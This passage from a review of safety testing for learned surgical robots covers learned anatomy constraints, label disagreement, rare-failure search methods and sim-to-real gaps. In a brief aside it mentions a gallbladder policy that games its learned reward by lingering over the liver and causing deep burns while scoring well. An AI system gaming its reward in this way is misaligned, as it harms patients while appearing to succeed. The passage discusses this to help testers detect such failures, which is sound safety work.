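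Madani, Namazi and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance*, trained the network on 2,627 images from 290 operations in 37 countries. Four experienced surgeons drew the Go and No-Go zones. On images kept out of training, the overlap between the network's zones and the surgeons' was 0.53 for the Go zone and 0.71 for the No-Go zone. The network classified about 95% of pixels correctly for both zones, but most pixels are far from either zone and easy to classify.

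*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) later compared the network with a separate panel of six experts. The network found only 52% of the area that the panel considered safe.

The most direct evidence on missed harm comes from 11 operations in which surgeons injured a bile duct. Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023) ran GoNoGoNet on videos of these operations in *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*. Four of the contacts that caused the injuries were in the No-Go zone, two were in the Go zone and five were outside both. A constraint that only kept a robot out of the No-Go zone would have ruled out four of these contacts. Keeping the robot inside the Go zone would have ruled out nine, but it would also forbid much safe cutting, because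 the network misses about half of the safe area. Eleven cases are too few for precise rates, but they show that the number of harmful contacts ruled out depends heavily on whether the robot may operate outside both zones.

Newer maps remain unproven. Corallino and colleagues include a 2024 successor by Protserov and colleagues, whose better version marked a Go zone 48% larger than the experts' and a No-Go zone 46% larger. The oversized No-Go zone forbids too much, but the oversized Go zone is more worrying because only 53% of the area that the network marked as safe was within the experts' Go zone. Cosma and colleagues describe a system for single-incision surgery that scored much better on held-out videos, with 0.97 for safe regions and 0.92 for dangerous ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. They found no study in which any such system reduced bile duct injuries, and few studies that reported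 results separately for severe inflammation or unusual anatomy.

### When surgeons disagree about the labels

These scores are calculated as if the surgeons' drawings were correct, but surgeons disagree with each other. In one study that Cosma and colleagues review, two people's outlines of the gallbladder's duct and artery overlapped by only 0.70, and the network's overlap was 0.65. A network that scored far above 0.70 might only have learned one person's habits. The 2026 pilot study *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* took its reference labels from a single expert and did not measure how closely different people agreed. According to the *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025), from the American surgical society SAGES, the laboratories working on a related safety check had used inconsistent labels, often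 from few annotators or non-experts.

Surgeons check for the critical view of safety before clipping anything. They must clear the area of fat, free the lower third of the gallbladder, and see exactly two structures entering it. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied videos that three experts had each rated. In 135 (27%) of the 495 training videos that the majority judged insufficient, one expert had judged the view sufficient.

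Errors concentrate in these disputed cases. Xiang and colleagues set a network's threshold so that it should wrongly approve at most 10% of insufficient videos on average. On new videos, it wrongly approved 8 of the 39 disputed ones, or 21%. A more accurate network does not necessarily help, because the better it predicts expert opinion, the higher it scores videos that some experts would pass. Those videos then make up more of the wrong approvals that the 10% limit allows.

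Setting the threshold to also protect disputed cases reduced the wrong approvals to 2 of 39, but the network then approved only 10% of the sufficient videos in time, down from 35%. Learned constraints involve the same trade-off, because a stricter constraint misses less harm but needlessly prohibits more actions.

Xiang and colleagues also give the smallest group for which anyone can certify an error rate. To show with confidence $1-\delta$ that the rate is at most $\alpha$, the group must contain $n$ cases with

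$$(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta.$$

Showing with 90% confidence that an error rate is at most 10% requires at least 22 cases, all without errors. For a rate of at most 1%, it requires at least 230. A team that wants to show with the same confidence that its constraint misses at most 1% of unusually placed ducts therefore needs at least 230 patients with such a duct.

### Measuring errors at the boundary

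Overlap is a poor measure of safety because the hook does damage at the edge of a zone. Suppose the true danger zone is a rectangle 40 millimetres wide and 30 high, and the learned zone stops 3 millimetres short along one of the 40-millimetre sides. The overlap is 27/30, or 0.90, which would be an excellent score, but the error uses up the whole 3-millimetre margin around the duct.

Distances between the two outlines are more informative. *Deep learning-assisted near-real-time identification of the inferior mesenteric artery and vein*, a study of vessel recognition in bowel surgery, recommends several measures. Mean surface distance is the average distance from points on one outline to the nearest point on the other. The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance is the value that 95% of these distances do not exceed. Boundary F1 measures how much of the two outlines matches within a chosen tolerance.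 In the rectangle example, measuring from the true outline gives a mean of about 0.9 millimetres and a 95th percentile of 3 millimetres, so the mean alone would not reveal the larger errors.

The percentile ignores 5% of the 140-millimetre outline, which is 7 millimetres, roughly the width of a bile duct. All three measures also give similar results whether the learned zone is too small or too large. So for a constraint, the tester should also record the direction of the error and report the greatest distance by which the true danger zone extends beyond the learned one. The tester has to convert this distance from pixels to millimetres, which requires knowing how far the tissue is from the camera.

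### A short audit

A tester can combine these checks as follows:

1. List the demonstrations behind the constraint, the patients whom the developers excluded, and the follow-up that supports calling each demonstration safe.
2. Infer the constraint again under several plausible rewards. Investigate any limit that appears or disappears.
3. Mark the areas and combinations of power and duration that no demonstration came near. Unless there is other evidence that they are safe, have the robot stop there and call the surgeon.
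4. Replay held-out operations to measure needless prohibition.
5. Test the edge of the permitted region on bench tissue, at the highest permitted power and for the longest permitted time, to measure missed harm.
6. If the constraint depends on recognising anatomy, measure how far the true danger zone extends beyond the learned one. Report disputed labels and unusual anatomy separately, with the number of patients in each group.
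7. Where the policy's inputs are simple enough, verify that it obeys the constraint. Then check the permitted behaviour against the harm measure, in case the constraint itself is wrong.

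## Searching a simulator for rare failures

The tests described so far work best when the tester knows where to look, such as at the edge of a permitted region. But an injury may happen only under an unlikely combination of conditions that nobody has thought of, such as a burst of smoke and a slipping grasp within a few seconds of each other in a patient with an unusual duct. To find such combinations, testers can run the policy on very many simulated patients and measure the harm in each run.

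*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. Engineers repairing a robot need examples of failures, while a hospital deciding whether to use it needs to know how often it fails. Even a method that is excellent at finding examples may not estimate that rate.

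### The cost of random testing

The simplest method draws patients and events at random, as often as they occur in real operations, and counts the failures. For a small failure rate $p$, the relative error of the estimate after $n$ runs is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, estimating the failure rate with an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the robot fails once in 100,000 operations, this takes ten million runs, or 116 days at one run a second. The runs have to be repeated whenever the policy changes.

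Showing that the failure rate is below a limit takes fewer runs. If the robot completes about 300,000 runs without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. However, a robot with a third of that failure rate would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 runs, and the team would then need more runs to show that its rate is below the limit.

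In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues showed how easily random testing misses failures. They used fewer than 300,000 attempts to train a simulated humanoid to stand. A typical trained policy fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so getting a 95% chance of seeing even one fall took more attempts than the training had. When they compared 50 versions of the policy, 36 never fell during random testing, so the results gave no way to choose among those 36.

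### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so:

1. Describe how often each disturbance $x$ occurs in real operations with a probability distribution $p(x)$.
2. Choose a second distribution $q(x)$ that produces failures often.
3. Run $n$ simulations with disturbances drawn from $q$.
4. Weight each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$ and average over all the runs.

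The estimate is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}].$$

If $q$ makes a disturbance a thousand times as common as it really is, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ assigns a nonzero probability to every disturbance that can cause a failure.

Suppose $x$ is the error in the gallbladder robot's estimate of the duct's position, measured in standard deviations. It follows a standard normal distribution, and the hook burns the duct whenever $x$ exceeds 4.265, which has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. The tester instead draws $x$ from a normal distribution of the same width centred on 4.265, so about half the runs fail. The weight is

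$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=e^{-4.265x+4.265^2/2}.$$

A failure at $x=4.265$ counts as 0.00011 of a failure, and one at $x=5$ as 0.000005. The relative error after $n$ runs is about $\sqrt{4.8/n}$, so reaching 10% takes 480 runs, or eight minutes at one run a second.

### A small reported error on a wrong estimate

Now suppose a position error in the other direction also causes harm, because the hook digs into the liver whenever $x$ is below −3.72. The chance of this is about 1 in 10,000, so the true failure rate is 11 in 100,000.

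The tester, who doesn't know about the second kind of failure, still samples around 4.265. The chance that a run has an $x$ below −3.72 is less than one in a thousand trillion. The 480 runs will give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000 with a reported error of 10%, although the true rate is eleven times as high. The formula is still correct on average, but only because it would give a failure in the missed region a weight of about 70 billion. The tester will almost certainly never see such a failure.

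Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this can happen with any such pair of regions if the second is less than three times as far from the centre as the first. As the failures get rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error calculated from the runs will very probably look acceptable. Corso and colleagues recommend checking for very large weights as a sign of a badly chosen distribution, but that check also fails to detect the problem here, because no runs fall in the missing region.

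A tester who knows about both regions can draw half the runs from around each, which gives an error of 10% after about 770 runs. But usually a program has to find the regions. The cross-entropy method, for example, fits a distribution to the most dangerous runs so far, draws new runs from it and repeats. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested it on simulated driving. In one scenario, the method drew too few failures from two parts of the failure region and too many from a rarer part. Its score for covering the true range of failures was 0.48, compared with 0.90 for a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples.

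Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the faster method and using the random tests' estimate if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. In the example, 50,000 random runs would contain about five failures in the liver, enough to expose the mistake. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) instead trains several sampling distributions that repel each other, so that they spread over different failure regions. This method performed well on engineering test problems with several such regions, without the number of regions being set in advance.

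Arief and colleagues aim for a safe upper bound instead of an exact estimate. They train a neural network to recognise the disturbances that cause failure, and set it so that it may mistake a safe disturbance for a dangerous one but never the reverse. Sampling from the enlarged region that the network labels dangerous overestimates the failure rate. A follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), reports valid upper bounds on a failure rate of about 1 in 85 million, in an artificial problem where failures lay in every direction. The original guarantee assumes that making a harmful disturbance larger never makes it harmless. Surgery can violate this assumption, since thin smoke might mislead a robot that would have stopped in thick smoke.

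### Splitting

Splitting, also known as subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. It needs a score for how close each run came to an injury, such as the heat dose at the duct. A typical version works as follows:

1. Run 1,000 random cases and rank them by the score.
2. Keep the 100 most dangerous. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold, which about 10% of random cases exceed.
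3. Make 900 new cases by slightly changing the ones kept. Undo any change that takes a case below the threshold, and accept changes towards rarer conditions less often, so that the cases keep their real relative frequencies.
4. Rank the cases again, raise the threshold and repeat until at least a tenth of the cases are injuries.
5. Multiply the fractions from all the stages.

In the first version of the example, with only the duct at risk, the thresholds for $x$ would be about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About a tenth of the cases in the last stage would exceed 4.265, so the estimate is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. This takes 4,600 runs and gives a relative error of at least 21%. Reducing the error to 10% would take more than 20,000 runs, compared with 480 for importance sampling, but the tester would not have to know in advance where the failures were.

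Splitting can also miss a region. If all the cases kept in an early stage lead towards the duct, their descendants may never reach the liver. Arief and colleagues warn that the method then underestimates the rate without any sign of trouble, just as importance sampling does. Splitting works poorly when the only result is yes or no. A tester who records only whether the gallbladder was perforated can't rank the cases until the first perforation occurs, but could use the stretch of the wall as a score instead.

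### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to attack the policy. A second learner, the adversary, chooses the disturbances at each step, such as a puff of smoke or a slip of the grasper, and learns which sequences cause a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, gave it the reward

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\-d & \text{if it ends without one}\\\log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

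$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ measures how far the run stayed from failure. The last line rewards the adversary for choosing likely disturbances. Its logarithms add up over a run to the log probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so if $R_E$ is large enough, the adversary looks first for a failure and then for the most likely way to cause it.

Suppose the gallbladder robot burns the duct once its estimate of the duct's position is off by 4 millimetres, and each second adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. The adversary could cause the burn with one jump of 4 millimetres or with an error of 0.4 millimetres in the same direction every second for ten seconds. The slow drift has about 1,300 times the probability density of the jump, so the adversary should learn to produce the drift. Engineers could then work on slow drift before sudden jumps.

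Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. They found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the adversary. Most of the sequences were very unlikely, but in one, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were told to do the same thing, a known weakness that the developers were working on. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, nobody knows whether a near-collision was impossible or the search failed to find one.

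They also ran two systems side by side and rewarded the adversary for making one fail but not the other. In 2,700 encounters, this search found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 in which only the older system did. A surgical team could run the same comparison after every retraining to look for simulated patients whom the new policy injures but the old one does not.

### Finding failures and measuring their rate

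Uesato and colleagues used the same predictor to find failures and to estimate how often they occur, so the amount of simulation each task needs can be compared. The predictor is a neural network that estimates the chance of failure from the starting conditions. A good policy fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, so they trained the predictor on failures of earlier, weaker versions of the policy. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions and ran the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the policy failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, which draws risky conditions more often and weights the results to correct for it.

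| Goal | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median runs) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate to within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

On the humanoid, the guided search was about 3,100 times as fast at finding a failure but only 34 times as fast at estimating the failure rate. Estimating the rate requires runs from every important kind of failure, not just a single failure.

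The predictor helps only if the failures of weaker policies are related to those of the final policy. In the invented training results for the gallbladder robot, lingering over the liver appeared only after ten million attempts. A predictor trained on earlier versions would have no examples of burns from lingering, so it could steer the search away from the patients most at risk. The method is therefore poorly suited to finding reward hacking by strong policies.

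*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the search added errors to its perceived position. Random testing found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. This result shows with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 1 in 670. After 1,000 training runs each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs, and a diffusion model that learned to generate dangerous errors caused one in 3.1% of its 300.

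Both methods chose errors to cause collisions, so neither percentage is the truck's collision rate. The higher percentage is also not clearly the better result, because adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern of failure, with errors much less likely than the diffusion model's. Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could still have braked in time. They found that four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were unavoidable, and they attribute the other five to the truck's planning software. In surgery, the same check would separate injuries that a better policy could have prevented from those caused by, say, a sudden tear that nobody could have controlled.

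Recent work on robot arms has mostly dealt with common failures. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) tested a hand-programmed controller that picks up objects. The first 20,000 runs, split between two arms, were spread evenly over a range of conditions, including the object's weight and, for one arm, its friction. Another 10,000 runs concentrated on conditions where that arm had succeeded 30–70% of the time. This maps the boundary between success and failure, but that arm had failed in 67% of its first runs. If failures occurred in only 1 in 100,000 of the conditions, 20,000 evenly spread runs would miss them all about 82% of the time, and the later runs would have no boundary to refine.

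*MANIGUARD* (2026) compared simulated and physical runs of three policies on a robot arm. The rates of safety violations in simulation barely correlated with those on the physical arm ($r=0.09$), but one policy knocked over the same object before opening a drawer in both settings. A failure found in simulation may therefore be useful even when the simulated failure rate is wrong.

### Searches for failures in surgical robots

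Published uses of importance sampling, splitting or adaptive stress testing on surgical robots are hard to find. The nearest established practice is fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce an error and watch what the robot does. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) reports 2,146 fault-injection experiments that corrupted the software of the RAVEN II, a surgical research robot, during a recorded movement. Most of the faults either had no visible effect or stopped the robot before the test could record one.

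*Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) imitated human mistakes and mechanical faults by making the instrument's position jump suddenly and setting its grasper to the wrong angle. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) injected similar faults into a simulation of a robot moving a block. Of the 651 injected faults, 498 caused an error. The robot dropped the block in 392 cases and failed to deliver it properly in 106.

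These experiments show which faults the robot can tolerate, but not how often it will fail, because the testers chose the faults rather than sampling them at their real frequencies. A fault that causes an error in 76% of tests may occur once a week in practice, or never.

### What to vary in surgery

For the gallbladder robot, a search should vary at least six kinds of condition.

| Condition | What the simulator changes | How it could cause an injury |
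|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Course of the ducts and arteries, thickness of the gallbladder wall, scarring | The duct runs where the policy expects none |
| Tissue stiffness | Resistance to pulling, strength of the attachment to the liver | A normal pull tears the gallbladder or drags the duct towards the hook |
| Bleeding | Source, rate and starting time | Blood hides the duct, or the robot uses more heat to stop the bleeding |
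| Smoke | Density and time to clear | The robot relies on an old estimate of the duct's position |
| Camera faults | Fogging, glare, delayed pictures, wrong calibration | The hook is not where the policy places it |
| Instrument wear | Slack cables, weak grip, cracked insulation | The grasper slips, or current burns tissue out of view |

Anatomy and stiffness are largely fixed when the operation starts, so a predictor like that of Uesato and colleagues can search over them. Bleeding, smoke and camera faults depend on timing, so they suit adaptive stress testing. A tester can use the predictor to choose a patient and adaptive stress testing to choose the events for that patient's operation.

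A tester can find failures using only plausible ranges for these conditions, but estimating the failure rate also requires knowing how often the conditions occur together. Suppose 4% of patients have severe inflammation, and each of them has independent 50% chances of stiff tissue, heavy bleeding and a hidden duct, while other patients have none of these problems. Each problem then affects 2% of all patients, and 1 patient in 200 has all three. A simulator that ignored inflammation and drew each problem independently at its 2% rate would produce all three in only 1 patient in 125,000.

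### Deciding what counts as a failure

Corso and colleagues define a failure as any violation of the system's specification. This definition is reasonable if people trust the specification, but the gallbladder robot's specification includes a learned constraint that may be wrong. If the tester uses this constraint to define failure, the search is circular and cannot reveal the constraint's errors.

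Suppose that in a million simulated operations, the hook comes within 3 millimetres of the duct in 10, and the duct receives an injurious heat dose in 200, mostly because the hook stays too long just outside the limit. Counting violations of the 3-millimetre constraint gives a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while counting injurious heat doses gives 1 in 5,000. If a filter also enforces the constraint during the runs, a tester who counts violations may find none. Importance sampling would estimate the violation rate with fewer runs, but that rate would still exclude most of the injurious doses.

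The harm measure therefore has to guide the search as well as decide which runs are failures. In adaptive stress testing, $d$ should be the gap between the heat dose and an injurious dose, not the hook's distance from the learned boundary. Using the learned reward as a guide would be worse. If splitting treated a low reward as a sign of danger, its first stage would discard the runs in which the lingering policy causes deep burns, because those runs receive high rewards.

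Bharadhwaj proposes that human auditors mark each stretch of a robot's run as acceptable or not. People cannot watch millions of runs, but surgeons could review the few hundred that the search ranks as most dangerous, along with some chosen at random.

### Conditions the search leaves out

A search can vary only what the simulator lets it vary. Warner and colleagues changed only the perceived position of one vehicle, so they could not have found a collision caused by a brake fault. In the ACAS X tests, sensors were noiseless and pilots always obeyed the system after a fixed delay, so the tests could not have revealed a near-collision that required a pilot to ignore an instruction.

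Suppose the gallbladder simulator has no smoke, and the tester estimates a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%. If smoke causes an additional injury in 1 operation in 2,000, the real rate is 51 in 100,000. Reducing the statistical error from 10% to 1% would make no useful difference. Testers should publish the conditions they held fixed next to the failure rate, and use some of the saved computing time to add missing conditions such as smoke.

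## What simulated results are worth when the simulator is wrong

Adding smoke to a simulator helps only if the simulated smoke hides the duct about as often, and for about as long, as real smoke does. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a robot's results in a simulator and in the physical world, and few surgical teams have measured it.

### What surgical simulators get wrong

Soft tissue is hard to simulate. The most faithful approach, the finite element method, divides an organ into small blocks and computes the forces in each. Shahid and colleagues note that it is too slow for the many attempts training requires. The fastest simulators instead use position-based dynamics, which shifts points in the tissue until they satisfy simple rules, such as staying a set distance apart. The tissue then looks right as it moves, but the forces can be wrong. The stiffness of living tissue also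 changes with stretch, direction and blood supply, but most simulators model an organ as one uniform elastic material.

| Process | Common simplification | What it could hide from a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Deformation | Uniform, elastic tissue | A normal pull that tears an inflamed gallbladder |
| Cutting | Tissue disappears when the tool touches it | Partial cuts, or tissue that sticks to the hook |
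| Heat | Usually left out | A deep burn |
| Bleeding | Usually left out | A duct that blood covers |
| Contact | Simple boxes in place of real surfaces | Pressing and scraping |

The robot is another source of error. According to the same review, friction and stretch in the cables that move the instruments can carry the tip 2–3 millimetres too far, and depth estimates from a two-lens endoscope can be off by 1–3 millimetres. Either error could use up the whole 3-millimetre margin around the duct in the gallbladder example. Renedo-Alonso and colleagues describe an early case of the gap between simulation and reality. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a cutting policy in a finite-element simulator. The policy cut accurately, but some physical runs ended in tangles and unwanted deformation.

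A team can measure the gap between simulated and real performance by running the same policy in simulation and on the real robot, ideally from matching starting positions, and subtracting the real success rate from the simulated one. A policy that succeeds in 90% of simulated runs and 70% of real ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap can be zero even when the simulator misses every real failure. For example, if the simulated robot fails on patients 1 to 5 out of 100 and the real one fails on patients 6 to 10, both succeed 95% of the time.

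### The paired studies in surgery

Shahid and colleagues count seven surgical studies that report both simulated and physical results, although their comparison table has eight rows. They report success-rate gaps from −10 to 50 percentage points.

| Task | In simulation | On a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling tissue aside | 100% success | 50% success |
| Steering a guidewire | 90% success, mean error 3.53 mm | 100% success, mean error 2.92 mm |
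| Moving a point inside tissue | Not given | Error of about 1.3 mm |
| Cutting rope or suture thread | Not given | 97.5% success |
| Steering a magnetic needle | 31 mm error with an ordinary simulator | 6 mm error with a simulator fitted to sensor data |
| Several keyhole tasks | Not given | Demonstrated in live animals |
| Clipping and cutting by SRT-H | Not given | 8 of 8 pig organs |
| Suturing in several steps | 52% success | Not given |

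Only the first two rows give a success rate for both settings, so the range from −10 to 50 comes from two studies. Elsewhere the review gives a third pair, about 100% in simulation and 73% on the robot, for moving a point inside tissue. It also says the needle study compares two ways of building a simulator and is not a true pair.

The 50-point gap comes from *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (2024), in which Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues trained a policy to grasp a sheet of tissue and pull it aside to reveal a marker underneath. In the physical version, the tissue was a silicone sheet fixed to a board. The policy worked from camera images, so the team also trained networks on recordings of 246 retractions to make simulated images look real. After training, the policy succeeded in every simulated attempt, but on the robot it succeeded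 from 16 of 32 starting positions.

To separate the causes, the team tested four setups. The real robot made the movements in all of them, but the images given to the policy differed.

| Pictures given to the policy | Successes | Average steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 32 of 32 | 2.9 |
| Simulated, converted to look real | 25 of 32 | 12.2 |
| Real | 16 of 32 | 14.6 |
| Real, passed through the converter | 13 of 32 | 18.1 |

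For the first two rows, the simulator copied the real gripper's position and used it to draw the scene. The first row used a policy trained on plain simulated pictures, and its perfect score suggests that the robot's imprecise mechanics had little effect here. The score is weaker evidence about the tissue, because the policy saw only simulated tissue. The lost successes came from converting the pictures and then replacing them with real ones.

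The errors in collision detection matter more for safety. The simulator detected contact by checking whether the gripper was inside a box around the undeformed tissue, and Scheikl and colleagues found this check more permissive than reality. They had to stop some physical runs because the gripper was pressing too hard on the sheet. A tester counting harmful contacts in this simulator would probably have found too few.

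The negative gap comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Real Learning With Domain Randomization for Autonomous Guidewire Navigation*. They trained a policy entirely in simulation to steer a guidewire, a thin wire that leads other instruments through a blood vessel, and then ran it on a physical robot. For the one target in the review's table, the policy did better on the robot than in simulation. They had varied the simulator's settings at random during training. If the simulated tests varied in the same way, they may have been harder than the physical set-up, in which case the better physical result would not be evidence that the simulator was accurate.

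The small samples also make these results less certain. With 16 successes in 32 attempts, the true success rate for pulling tissue aside could be from about 32% to 68%. The review's table doesn't give the number of attempts for the guidewire. If there were ten in each setting, the outcome of a single attempt would account for the difference. Studies of this size can measure a gap in average success, but they would not reveal a failure that happens once in thousands of operations.

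### A simulator learned from video

Developers can train a network, called a world model, to predict from video what a movement will do, instead of programming the physics of tissue. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) adapted a general video model from NVIDIA to the research version of the da Vinci robot, training it on recordings that pair each video frame with the movements of the instruments. One version learned from 3,036 recordings of needle and knot tasks on a practice pad (about 13 hours), and another from 16,506 recordings of gallbladder surgery on pig organs (about 18 hours).

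A policy runs inside the model in a loop:

1. The loop starts with the first picture of a real trial.
2. The policy receives the picture and outputs its next movements.
3. The world model takes the picture and 12 movements, and generates the next 12 pictures, or 1.2 seconds of video.
4. The last generated picture goes back to the policy, and the loop repeats until it reaches a limit of 500 to 1,000 steps.
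5. People watch the finished video and decide whether the policy succeeded. For the practice-pad tasks, a second network can do this instead. It counts the run as a failure if something impossible, such as a gripper passing through an object, appears before the success.

The team tested half-trained and fully trained versions of three policies on four practice-pad tasks. It ran ten real trials of each combination and simulated each trial three times from the same first picture. The simulated success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.72 when people judged the videos and at 0.76 when the network did.

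Correlation does not reveal whether the simulated rates are too high, so Zbinden and colleagues also used two other measures. Let $S_i$ be the simulated success rate of policy $i$ and $R_i$ its real one. The mean bias error is the average difference:

$$\mathrm{MBE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-R_i).$$

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how badly the simulator ranks policies. For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference in success among those pairs, and averages these values over all policies:

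$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,|R_i-R_j|\,\mathbb{1}[i\text{ and }j\text{ in the wrong order}].$$

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, and simulated rates of 90%, 70% and 75%. The mean bias error is 0.15. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.10, so the MMRV is $(0+0.10+0.10)/3$, or about 0.07.

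### Invented successes

Zbinden and colleagues first trained the model only on successful recordings. Its videos often showed successes that could not have happened, such as a needle snapping into a badly aligned gripper. The team then recorded failures, added them to the training data and compared the two versions of the model.

| Training recordings | Mean bias error | MMRV | Average correlation |
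|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 0.325 | 0.146 | 0.62 |
| Successes and failures | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.71 |

The failures removed more than half of the bias but barely changed the ranking, because a bias that raises every policy's score by a similar amount doesn't change their order. A developer could use either version to choose between policies, but neither gives a usable failure rate. If a policy really fails 40% of the time, the average bias would make its simulated failure rate 7.5% with the first version and 26% with the second.

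In a small test of the gallbladder version, one policy succeeded in 7 of 9 real trials and 8 of 9 simulated ones. Nine trials of each kind are too few to estimate a bias. This version was trained on recordings that included recoveries from mistakes but no failures, the same condition that produced the larger bias on the practice pad.

Newer models of general robot tasks rank policies better. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes one that also learns how attempts fail. Across six policies, with 90 matched sessions each, its success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and an MMRV of 0.002. The model generated each video from the first image and the policy's sequence of movements, so errors in the video could not affect the policy's choice of movements, whereas they can in the loop that Zbinden and colleagues used.

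A simulator can predict success rates well and still get the failures wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with reference runs in conventional simulators and on a humanoid robot. In one set of two-armed tasks, the models' rates for two broad types of failure, choosing the wrong action and carrying out the right one badly, were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the model that best tracked success rates was poor at predicting the stage at which each policy tended to fail.

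The same benchmark includes pairs of nearly identical scenes where a small change, such as moving a basket, sharply lowers a policy's success rate. The world models understated this drop in 95.2% of the tests on the two-armed tasks. A surgical model with this fault might show the gallbladder robot working safely around a duct a few millimetres out of place when the real robot would burn it.

Learned simulators can also underestimate success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a model called Ctrl-World does this because of errors in contact and motion. A tester therefore has to measure each simulator's bias rather than assume its direction.

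### Failures too rare to record

Adding failures to the training data works for failures that someone has recorded. An event that happens once in 100,000 attempts has about a 3% chance of appearing at all in 3,036 recordings. If it is missing, the model has to predict what happens next from other recordings, nearly all of which continue normally. A tester could then see a simulated success where the real attempt would have injured the patient.

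Developers can stage failures on the bench, as Zbinden and colleagues did with needles, but only the kinds they think of. A model trained on video will also leave out harms that no camera shows, such as a deep burn.

Testing a policy in a simulator built from a related model creates a further risk, because both may contain the same error about how tissue behaves, and the test would then confirm it. *Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turned a surgical video model into a policy that predicts upcoming images together with its own movements. The policy's weights come from the same NVIDIA model family as Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, so testing it there would carry this risk. Bao and colleagues used a conventional surgical simulator, which avoids this problem but has the usual gap between simulation and reality.

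### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A tester can measure a simulator's bias on a few cases and use it to correct the results on many. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots. The tester draws cases at random from the population of interest, simulates all of them, and also runs a random few on the physical robot. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the corrected failure rate is

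$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i),$$

where the first term averages $N$ runs that exist only in simulation. In the second term, $Y_i$ is the real result and $f_i$ the simulated result of the same case, for $n$ paired cases.

Suppose a robot fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated gallbladder operations. The team also runs 100 paired trials on bench organs, each done once by the real robot and once in simulation. The real robot fails 6 times and the simulated one 3 times, and both fail on 2 of the organs. The real failure rate in these trials is 3 percentage points higher than the simulated rate, so adding 3 points to the original 2% gives a corrected failure rate of 5%.

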